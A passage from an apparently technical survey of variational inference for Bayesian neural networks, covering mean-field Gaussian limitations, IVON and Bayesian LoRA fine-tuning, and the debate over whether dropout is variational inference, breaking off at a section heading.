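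The other two experiments tested the uncertainty itself. In one, on a noisy curve, the range of predictions widened where there were no training points, while an ordinary network's range stayed narrow. In the other, an agent decided whether to eat mushrooms. An edible one earned 5 points. A poisonous one lost the agent 35 points half the time and otherwise earned 5, an average loss of 15. For each decision, the agent drew two sets of weights, averaged their predictions and took the action with the higher predicted reward. It tried both options from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated reward ate nothing for about a thousand steps.

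These results show that the learned noise can be useful, but none of the experiments compared it with a posterior. Blundell and colleagues noted that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty, though they did not find that this caused too little exploration in practice.

### What independent weights lose

In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the mean-field Gaussian was far too confident about their sum. It can also be too uncertain about other predictions. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the exact posterior is normal with a variance of 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. The prediction for an input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The mean-field Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence gives each weight a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, which is the variance one weight would have if the other were known. The variances of the predictions are then:

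| Distribution over the weights | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Best mean-field Gaussian by KL divergence | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Independent weights with the correct variances | 2 | 2 |

The fitted variance is a tenth of the correct value for the first input and almost twice the correct value for the second. A posterior like this arises when most of the training inputs lie along the direction (1, −1), so the fit is most overconfident in the direction with the least data. Changing the individual variances can't fix this, because any distribution with independent weights gives both inputs the same predictive variance, the sum of the two weights' variances.

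### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

A real network is not linear, so it is less obvious what independence does to its predictions. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a theorem for one common case. The network must be fully connected, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its weights must have independent normal distributions. Take two inputs $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it, and an input $\mathbf r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

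$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf q)].$$

The same holds if the line crosses at a right angle a plane on which one input coordinate is zero, and $\mathbf r$ is closer to that plane than $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ are. So if the predictions at two clusters of data each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation at such a point between them can't exceed 0.14, however wide the gap. This bound applies to every mean-field Gaussian, so a better optimiser or a different prior wouldn't remove it.

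Most of the proof idea fits in one formula. Hold the first layer's weights fixed, and write $h_i(\mathbf x)$ for the output of hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ for its output weight and $b$ for the constant added at the end. Since the output weights are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\,h_i(\mathbf x)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $h_i(\mathbf x)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. This function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and a sum of such functions with positive coefficients is also convex. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would have extra terms, which could be negative and make the sum non-convex. The randomness of the first layer adds a part that isn't convex but is still restricted enough to give the inequality. Monte Carlo dropout has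 an even stricter limit in this kind of network if it doesn't drop inputs, because its variance is then always convex.

Exact inference in a linear model also gives a convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference gives for a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of points in two dimensions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it widens gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the data. The mean-field Gaussian gave as little uncertainty in the gap as at the clusters. Since the model and prior were shared, this difference is good evidence that the approximation caused the low uncertainty in the gap.

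An earlier paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), reported that the standard regression benchmarks don't adequately test for this failure. It also found that MacKay's normal approximation did far better between clusters when combined with a linear approximation of the network.

### Whether depth helps

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with independent weights can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely. Their construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. One computes the desired mean and has an almost fixed output weight. The other computes the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The earlier layers are almost free of noise.

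But training may not find a good distribution even when the family contains one. Foong and colleagues measured the spread at 300 points along the line joining the two clusters, in networks of increasing depth. Between the clusters, the mean-field standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and extra layers did not help. They also started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Maximising the evidence lower bound removed that uncertainty, so the objective itself must be at least part of the cause. This makes sense in terms of message length, because the construction relies on many very precise weights, which take more bits to encode.

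This failure can lead to poor decisions. One experiment chose which of 11,934 records from a ship propulsion dataset to label, starting with five random ones and adding 50 where the model's predictions were most uncertain. With one hidden layer, choosing by uncertainty gave the Gaussian process a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the 50 were chosen at random. For the mean-field network, it raised the error from 0.15 with random choice to 0.94, barely better than always predicting the average. None of the records selected using the mean-field network came from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, the network's error was about the same with both methods, at 0.31 and 0.32.

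*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) defends mean-field Gaussians in deep networks. It points out that predictions depend on the function a network computes, and that independent weights in several layers can act like correlated weights in one. Suppose two effective weights are $ac$ and $bc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent with mean 1. If $a$ and $b$ have variance 0.01 and $c$ has variance 0.1, the products have a correlation of 0.9, as in the example above. The paper proves that, in a linear network, three layers are enough to allow a correlation between any two effective weights.

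They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the posteriors of small networks of varying depth, each with about 1,000 weights. They then fitted two normal distributions to one peak of each posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations lost a lot of information in shallow networks but very little in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, published methods with and without correlations had similar accuracy.

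Foong and colleagues replied that Farquhar and colleagues had measured accuracy on classification benchmarks and distances between distributions over weights, whereas their own tests compared predictions with those of the exact posterior under the same prior. The two sets of results are compatible. Deep networks can have good mean-field approximations and classify familiar kinds of photographs well, even if training still removes the uncertainty in gaps between the data. The comparison of predictions is more relevant to reading the spread as a degree of belief, though it covers only small regression problems.

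Mean-field approximations can get worse as networks get wider. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) studied networks with activation functions such as tanh, for which flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. They assumed normal noise and a standard normal prior, with each layer's output scaled down to suit its width. As the width grows without limit, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian return to those of the prior, as if there had been no data, even though the exact posterior's predictions do not.

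The proof has two main steps. First, the best $q$ must have an evidence lower bound at least as high as the prior's, which caps its KL divergence from the prior at a level that doesn't depend on the width. Second, for a given KL divergence, the most $q$ can shift the average prediction is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. With one hidden layer of a million units, a single input equal to 1 and a KL divergence of 50 nats, the shift is at most 0.05. The bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, and the theorem fails for ReLU units. Even so, the fit got worse with width on every dataset Coker and colleagues tried, including with ReLU units.

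### Richer families and hypernetworks

The direct remedy is to allow correlations between weights, but this requires far more parameters. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights. A mean-field Gaussian for it has 20,000 parameters, while a Gaussian with all the correlations has about 50 million. Researchers have therefore tried restricted patterns of correlation, mixtures of Gaussians, and distributions generated by a second network.

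The last of these is a Bayesian hypernetwork, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2017. The hypernetwork $g$ takes random noise $z$ and outputs weights $w=g(z)$ for the main network. Training adjusts $g$, and the resulting distribution over $w$ can have correlations and several peaks. The difficulty is the KL term, which requires the density $q(w)$. If $g$ is invertible, the density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

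$$\log q(w)=\log p(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|.$$

If $g$ isn't invertible, $q$ is an implicit distribution: we can sample from it but not evaluate its density, so the KL term has to be estimated another way. A hypernetwork that turns a few random numbers into millions of weights also produces weights only on a low-dimensional surface in weight space, so its KL divergence from an ordinary prior is infinite. Krueger and colleagues kept $g$ invertible and reduced the computation by generating only a scale factor for each unit. The other weights were fixed after training, so the approximate posterior covered only the scale factors.

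If a variational family includes all the mean-field Gaussians, its best evidence lower bound is at least as high as theirs. The family may still be harder to optimise over, and maximising the bound still tends to leave out peaks of the posterior.

### Training large networks with IVON

Variational inference was also hard to use on large networks for years. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) largely removed this obstacle with an optimiser called IVON. The standard optimiser, AdamW, keeps a running value for each weight that sets its step size. IVON replaces this value with a running estimate of the curvature, $h$. At each step, it draws weights from $q$, computes the gradient, and multiplies it by $(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The product equals the curvature on average. The variance is then $\sigma^2=1/(\lambda(h+\delta))$, where $\lambda$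 is usually the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. This is the same balance as in Bayes by Backprop, with almost the same amount of computation as AdamW.

Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On ImageNet, a network with 26 million weights reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON, 75.2% with AdamW and 76.6% with plain gradient descent. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, was 2.2 percentage points with IVON, 6.6 with AdamW and 3.8 with gradient descent.

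Most of the gain in accuracy remained without averaging over the posterior. Using only the mean weights gave 77.3% on ImageNet, and averaging over 64 draws added less than 0.2 points. Shen and colleagues suspect that training with noise helps partly because it steers the weights towards flat regions, where small changes to them do little harm. Averaging mattered more for calibration. On a smaller set of photographs with 100 classes, averaging reduced one network's calibration error from 15.2 points to 2.1.

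An earlier version of IVON also won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior that took a lot of computation to produce. This is more direct evidence for the Bayesian interpretation than accuracy is. However, the winning entry combined five separately trained copies, so the result doesn't show how well a single mean-field Gaussian would have done. In Shen and colleagues' tests on small photographs, averaging five ordinary networks gave 93.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for one IVON network and 94.4% for five IVON networks.

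### Fine-tuning language models

Recent work mostly applies variational inference to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a particular task. This work usually uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. As *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the correction to an $n\times d$ matrix of weights is the product of an $n\times r$ matrix and an $r\times d$ matrix, with $r$ small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, this means learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The distribution $q$ covers only the learned numbers.

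Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on six sets of reasoning and reading questions. They compared IVON with AdamW, with a version of MacKay's normal approximation, and with BLoB, which applies Bayes by Backprop to one of the two small matrices. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
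|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 |
| Normal approximation after training | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 10.9 |
| BLoB, average of 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| IVON, means only | 80.8% | 13.3 |
| IVON, average of 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1 |

All the Bayesian methods greatly reduced overconfidence, but the most accurate method was not the best calibrated. Cong and colleagues also improved calibration by setting the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero after training, so the distribution they used for prediction was no longer the one that maximised the evidence lower bound. On school mathematics problems, with a different three-billion-weight model and a majority vote over 32 answers, accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's means and 68.7% with draws from $q$.

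The objective has changed little since Blundell and colleagues' work. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) starts from the same expected log likelihood and KL term, and the same way of drawing weights as a mean plus scaled noise. Methods differ in where they put the randomness. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) places a normal distribution over a set of auxiliary variables and draws the weights given those. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) confines the randomness to the last layer. Its method runs the rest of the model once and then draws the last layer many times, which takes little compute, whereas most rival methods run the whole model for every draw. On models with seven and eight billion weights, it had better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods across six benchmarks.

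All these methods treat the original model's weights as known. If that model has learned something false that fine-tuning doesn't correct, every draw from $q$ is likely to repeat it, and the draws will agree.

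## The derivation of dropout as variational inference

Blundell and colleagues set out to approximate a posterior and derived a training procedure from that aim. Dropout, by contrast, was a standard way to prevent overfitting before Gal and Ghahramani argued that people who trained with it were already doing variational inference.

### A regulariser that removes units at random

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout for large networks with small training sets. Dropout omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training example is presented. Because the particular units that would correct a unit's errors may be missing, each unit has to detect a feature that is useful in many contexts. On the MNIST digits, the best standard network without extra tricks had made 160 errors on 10,000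 test images. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

At test time, Hinton and colleagues kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights, since twice as many units are active as during training. For a classifier with one hidden layer of $n$ units, the output of this "mean network" is exactly the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, of the predictions of all $2^n$ networks that dropout can produce. So they already thought of dropout as a computationally efficient way to average many networks that share weights. But they contrasted it with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each network by its posterior probability, whereas dropout with a probability of 0.5 weights all the networks equally.

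### Gal and Ghahramani's argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that the usual dropout loss is a rescaled version of minus the evidence lower bound. For a network that predicts quantities, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert y_n-\hat y_n\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\lVert M_i\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $M_i$ is the matrix of trained weights in layer $i$, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\hat y_n$ is the output for example $n$ with a freshly drawn set of units missing. (Constants added at each unit have a similar penalty, left out here.) The Bayesian model assumes that outcomes have normal noise with precision $\tau$, which means a variance of $1/\tau$. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\ell^2$. The length-scale $\ell$ expresses how smooth we expect the function to be, and a longer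 one favours smaller weights. The argument then has four steps:

1. **The random masks define a distribution over weights.** Removing a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, dropout therefore draws its weight matrices from a distribution $q$, defined by $W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i)$, where each entry of the mask $z_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts only the $M_i$.
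2. **One mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of the data term.** The expected log likelihood is a sum over examples, $\sum_n\mathbb E_{q(w)}[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)]$, and a single draw from $q$ estimates each term without bias.
3. **The KL term reduces approximately to weight decay.** Up to a constant, $\mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w))\approx\sum_i\frac{p\,\ell^2}{2}\lVert M_i\rVert^2$.
4. **Rescaling gives the dropout loss.** Dividing minus the evidence lower bound by $\tau N$ turns the data term into the average squared error above, and the KL term into $\sum_i\frac{p\,\ell^2}{2\tau N}\lVert M_i\rVert^2$.

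So the dropout loss and the variational objective have the same minimum if $\lambda=p\,\ell^2/(2N\tau)$. The second step is valid even though a posterior concerns one setting of the weights shared by all the examples, while dropout uses a different mask for each. This is because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms share a draw.

Rearranging the condition on $\lambda$ gives the noise precision that a trained network implies:

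$$\tau=\frac{p\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

For example, with $p=0.9$, $\ell=1$, 1,000 examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, the precision is 4.5, which corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.47. With 10,000 examples and the same settings, the standard deviation is 1.5, even though the outcomes are no noisier. Holding the precision at 4.5 with the same weight decay would instead narrow the prior, as described earlier. Keeping the same model as the data accumulate requires a weight decay inversely proportional to the number of examples. In classification, $\tau$ is set to 1, and the weight decay determines the length-scale.

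Gal and Ghahramani presented the model as a deep Gaussian process, a chain of Gaussian processes in which each takes the previous one's output as input. They wrote the covariance of the first process as an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then replaced it with an average over a finite number. This gives a finite network with a normal prior on its weights, so one can work through the four steps without mentioning Gaussian processes.

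Gal and Ghahramani stressed that their result needs no simplifying assumptions about how people use dropout, but it leaves out some common uses. The derivation calls for weight decay, which Hinton and colleagues did not use in their main experiments. They instead capped the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. The derivation also calls for dropout before every layer of weights, which Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged was not usual practice. Layers without dropout get point estimates, like those of a MAP network.

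The third step is the weakest. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) give the details in an appendix. They replace each of the two possible values of a unit's weight vector, $m$ and zero, with a narrow normal distribution:

$$q(w)=p\,\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2 I)+(1-p)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The entropy of this mixture has no exact formula. The derivation approximates it by assuming that the two normals hardly overlap, on the grounds that this holds for wide layers whose trained weights are spread out like draws from a normal distribution. The assumption is fairly harmless, because ignoring the overlap changes the entropy by at most $\log 2$ (0.69 nats) per unit.

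The width $\sigma$ causes more trouble, because the KL term contains $-\log\sigma$ for every weight, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Gal and Ghahramani reply that one can set $\sigma$ to machine epsilon, the relative precision of a computer's arithmetic, which is about $10^{-33}$ in one high-precision format. Then $-\log\sigma$ is about 76 nats per weight, and since it doesn't depend on $M_i$, it doesn't affect which trained weights are best.

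That is correct, but dropout finds the best distribution only among those whose width $\sigma$ is fixed at practically zero. With widths this small, the KL divergence from the prior is about 75 million nats for a network with a million weights. If training could adjust $\sigma$, maximising the evidence lower bound would make $\sigma$ much larger, as happens in Bayes by Backprop, where the prior and the curvature of the loss set the width.

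### Predictions from repeated passes

If $q$ approximates the posterior, then averaging predictions over $q$ approximates the posterior predictive distribution. Monte Carlo dropout does this by running the network $T$ times on the same input $x$, with new masks each time. Write $\hat y_t$ for the output of pass $t$. For a single output, the estimates are

$$\mathbb E[y]\approx\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[y]\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\bar y^{\,2}.$$

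The first part of the variance, $1/\tau$, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which this model assumes is the same for every input. The rest, the variance of the passes, is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four passes give 2, 3, 3 and 4, and $\tau$ is 4.5. The mean is 3, the passes have a variance of 0.5 and the noise adds 0.22, so the predictive standard deviation is 0.85. For a classifier, we average the class probabilities over the passes and can apply the entropy formula to the list of predictions.

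The method became popular because it works on a network already trained with dropout and because the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani warned that the uncertainty is not calibrated, since its scale depends on the prior and the activation function. In their example, an input with a standard deviation of 5 is among the most uncertain for one model and among the least uncertain for another.

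Recent introductions still present this interpretation. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes each pass as one sample from the approximate posterior, and *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) describes training with dropout and weight decay as implicitly optimising the evidence lower bound. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) states the equivalence more carefully, as conditional on a "KL condition", which requires the KL term to lead to the same optimisation problem as weight decay. The third step needs to establish this condition.

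### A divergence that is undefined

Without the narrow normals, dropout's $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of points in weight space, one for each mask. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) that the KL divergence to the posterior is then undefined. Ghahramani had helped develop the original argument.

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is defined only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set to which $p$ gives zero probability. A normal prior gives zero probability to any finite set of points, and so does the posterior, which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled. But $q$ gives probability one to a finite set of points. By convention, the divergence is then infinite, whatever the trained weights are, so minimising it cannot favour one choice of weights over another.

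Hron and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions, one spread over a whole plane and the other confined to a line in that plane. The line has no area, so the first distribution assigns it probability zero, while the second assigns it probability one. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of two densities, but the first density is a probability per unit of area and the second is a probability per unit of length, so their ratio has no fixed value.

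Two repairs already existed: Gal and Ghahramani's narrow normals, and a proposal in Gal's thesis to replace both the prior and $q$ with distributions over a shared finite grid of values. Both were supposed to give the same best weights, but a grid is discrete, and the thesis connects it to the continuous space through a "continuous relaxation" without giving precise details. Hron and colleagues point out that defining the relaxation as whatever satisfies the KL condition would risk assuming the conclusion. Gal's argument also needs the expected squared length of a unit's weight vector to grow without limit as the layer widens, but people usually scale the initial weights to prevent this.

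Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective. A single weight is enough to see why. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution, and dropout keeps the weight at its trained value $m$ with probability 0.5 and otherwise sets it to zero. The KL divergence from the prior, in nats, depends on the repair:

| Repair | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 1.36 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
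| Normal noise, $\sigma=0.001$ | 5.96 | 6.71 | 0.75 |
| Normal noise, $\sigma=10^{-33}$ | 75.04 | 75.79 | 0.75 |
| Grid with cells 0.001 wide | 7.38 | 8.13 | 0.75 |

The divergence itself depends entirely on the repair, but the difference between the two trained values doesn't. It equals $\frac p2(2^2-1^2)$, which is the weight-decay term from the third step. The theorem makes this general. As the noise shrinks or the grid gets finer, one can subtract a growing constant from the KL divergence, the same constant for every $q$ of this type, and what remains converges to

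$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

where $q(w)$ is now the probability of a point and $p(w)$ is a density. Hron and colleagues call this the Quasi-KL divergence. In the example it is 0.48 for $m=1$ and 1.23 for $m=2$. Its gradients with respect to the trained weights are identical to those of the objective Gal and Ghahramani used, so the dropout loss does have a well-defined variational objective behind it.

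To see what this objective favours when $p$ is the posterior, let $S$ be the set of points that $q$ can produce. The Quasi-KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S)-\log Z_S,$$

where $Z_S$ is the posterior density added up over $S$, and $p_S$ is the posterior density on $S$ rescaled to add up to one. The first part is small if $q$ divides its probability among its points in proportion to their posterior density. The second is small if the points lie where that density is high.

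Hron and colleagues worked out one case in which minimising it gives a sensible answer. If the posterior is normal and $q$ is a normal distribution confined to fewer dimensions, the best $q$ covers the directions in which the posterior varies most and has the correct variance along them. This is principal component analysis. In the earlier example of two weights with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best $q$ on a line gives the input (1, 1) the correct predictive variance of 3.8, but gives the input (1, −1) a variance of 0 instead of 0.2. The mean-field Gaussian gave both inputs 0.38.

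But this good result depends on being free to choose the line and the spread along it, and dropout has much less freedom. Training sets the $M_i$, which determine all the other points, and a fixed dropout rate determines the points' probabilities. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that these points are the trained weights and their projections onto the axes and planes through the origin, regardless of where the posterior has its peaks. Dropout therefore uses a distribution with many peaks even when the posterior has only one.

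Unlike the ordinary divergence, the Quasi-KL divergence doesn't have a minimum of zero, and the corresponding bound is not guaranteed to lie below $\log p(D)$, the quantity MacKay used to compare models. Choosing a length-scale by maximising the bound could therefore favour a model only because it happens to fit dropout's few points. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why people have to choose the prior's settings by performance on held-out data.

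Dropout satisfies a divergence claim in the earlier sense, with the Quasi-KL divergence in place of the KL divergence. Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising the Quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior in general.

### Gaussian noise and a posterior that does not exist

Dropout also works with other kinds of noise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit's output by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, matches the relative variance of ordinary dropout, so keeping half the units corresponds to $\alpha=1$. Kingma, Salimans and Welling gave this version its own variational derivation in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015).

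Dropout noise can be treated as noise on the weights. In the simplest version, each weight has an independent normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance $\alpha\theta^2$, so the noise is proportional to the weight. Sampling a separate set of weights for every example would be slow, but the weights affect a layer only through the sums they produce. These sums are also normal, so they can be sampled directly. For a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs, this takes 1,000 random draws per example instead of a million.

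Without weight decay, dropout training adjusts $\theta$ only to maximise the expected log likelihood. For this to be variational inference, the KL term must not depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues showed that only the log-uniform prior, with density proportional to $1/|w|$, has this property. It treats all scales alike, so a weight is as likely to have a size between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. They connected this prior with the way computers store numbers to a limited number of significant digits. With this prior, the KL term limits how many digits of each weight the network can learn. Making $\alpha$ adjustable lets training set a separate dropout rate for each layer, unit or weight.

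The log-uniform prior is improper because its total is infinite and so cannot be rescaled to one. An improper prior can still give a proper posterior. For example, a flat prior over all numbers gives a normal posterior for an average estimated from measurements with normal noise. But Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, proved that the log-uniform prior generally does not give a proper posterior in neural networks.

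Their example has one weight. The probability of the outcome $y=1$ for input $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-xw})$, and the only observation is $y=1$ at $x=1$. The posterior density would then be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|w|}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

For any $k>0$, the likelihood is at least $1/(1+e^{-k})$ for all weights above $k$, so the total there is

$$\int_k^\infty\frac{1}{w}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}\,dw\;>\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-k}}\int_k^\infty\frac{dw}{w}=\infty.$$

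With $k=1$, for instance, the likelihood is at least 0.73, and each further factor of ten in $w$ adds at least 1.68 to the total. The same happens near zero, where the likelihood is close to 0.5 and each factor of ten closer to zero adds at least another 1.15 from the positive weights alone.

More data can fix the first problem but not the second. If we also observe $y=0$ at $x=1$, the likelihood falls off quickly for large weights of either sign, but it is still 0.25 at $w=0$, so the unnormalised posterior still has infinite mass near zero. In general, the posterior is improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at a point where some weight is zero. This holds for standard networks with ordinary data, so the variational distribution has no proper posterior to approximate.

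One might hope to avoid this by limiting the size of the weight, as a computer does anyway. But then the answer depends on the limits. With the single observation $y=1$, the posterior mean of the weight is as follows:

| Allowed sizes of the weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 72 |
| 0.000001 to 1,000,000 | about 36,000 |

Hron and colleagues show that, as the limits widen, the mean can converge to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how fast each limit moves. The last two rows widen both limits by the same factor, and the researchers compare this to switching to a more precise number format. The limits are therefore a prior assumption that needs justification.

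Training still works despite the prior's infinite total mass because the objective depends on the prior only through the average of $\log|w|$ over a normal distribution, which is finite. Hron and colleagues found that, apart from a constant, the KL term depends only on $u=\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a weight's distribution, and always increases with $u$. When $u$ is large, making the mean ten times larger relative to the noise adds about 2.3 nats to the KL term, which is the information in one decimal digit. During training, the data term pushes the weights towards the best fit, while the KL term pushes them towards small means and large noise.

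The method is still a form of penalised maximum likelihood, and it may well give accurate networks. Hron and colleagues compare it to the Lasso, a regression method whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. No posterior fixes the balance between fit and penalty, so one can multiply the penalty by any positive constant. But there is also no longer a Bayesian reason to interpret the learned noise as uncertainty about the weights.

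Kingma and colleagues' other version is closer to ordinary dropout, because all the outgoing weights of a unit share one random factor. These weights then lie on a line through the origin, so the KL divergence is undefined for the reason already given. Treating only the random factors as uncertain, and the trained weights as fixed parameters of the model, avoids this problem. The approximate posterior over the factors is then valid, but nothing penalises the trained weights, so the network may overfit.

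### Noise as part of the prior

Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian Encourages Dropout*, had already treated only the masks as uncertain. Every mask has a positive prior probability, so the KL divergence between an approximate posterior over masks and the prior is finite. In this reading, ordinary dropout uses the prior over masks as its approximate posterior, so the KL term is zero, and training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data given the trained weights.

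Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, also assign the noise to the prior, but keep a prior on the weights. If a weight has a normal prior with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and dropout multiplies it by a random 0 or 1, the prior on the product is

$$p\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma_0^2)+(1-p)\,\delta_0,$$

where $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior and use it to select which variables belong in a regression. All the outgoing weights of a unit share the same switch, so the prior selects whole units. The equivalence is exact and holds for any activation function. Other kinds of noise correspond to other priors that shrink weights towards zero.

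Under this model, dropout training approximates a MAP estimate of the weights. The exact objective is the logarithm of the average likelihood over masks, plus the log prior on the weights. Dropout instead uses the average of the log-likelihoods, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Suppose that, for a given set of weights, two equally probable masks give the data probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The exact data term is $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, while dropout's is −1.20. The two terms are equal only if all the masks fit the data equally well, so dropout favours weights that work under every mask.

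Nalisnick and colleagues narrowed the gap by averaging the likelihood over several masks before taking the logarithm. They also tried a variant that weights each mask by its rank. On each of seven small regression datasets, the rank-based variant had a lower test error than Gal and Ghahramani had reported for ordinary dropout, but its predictive log likelihood was worse on two of them.

This reading avoids the objections to the variational readings. A prior may assign positive probability to exactly zero, and the training objective doesn't involve a KL divergence between incompatible distributions. A fixed dropout rate also makes sense if it belongs to the prior. Because the model is separate from the method of inference, one could in principle sample from its exact posterior.

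However, this reading explains only why training with dropout helps. A MAP estimate has no spread, and the variation between passes comes from switches drawn from the prior, regardless of the data. Maeda's experiment shows that the data can be very informative about the switches. It used 2,000 training examples with 1,000 input features, of which only 100 were informative about the label. When Maeda let training adjust a separate dropout rate for each feature, the rates became low only for the informative features, and accuracy moved closer to the theoretical limit. A single adjustable rate for all the features fell to zero and gave no benefit.

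In ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, people choose the dropout rate by hand, often for accuracy. The rate strongly affects the spread of the predictions, and if every unit is kept there is no spread. None of the derivations shows that the spread at the chosen rate is about the right size, so researchers have checked it directly. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), for example, compares it with the spread from Gaussian processes.

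## Whether the spread of a dropout network behaves like a posterior

Exact posterior predictions usually narrow as data accumulate and are wider for inputs far from the data. Researchers have looked for both properties in dropout's predictions.

### Early results

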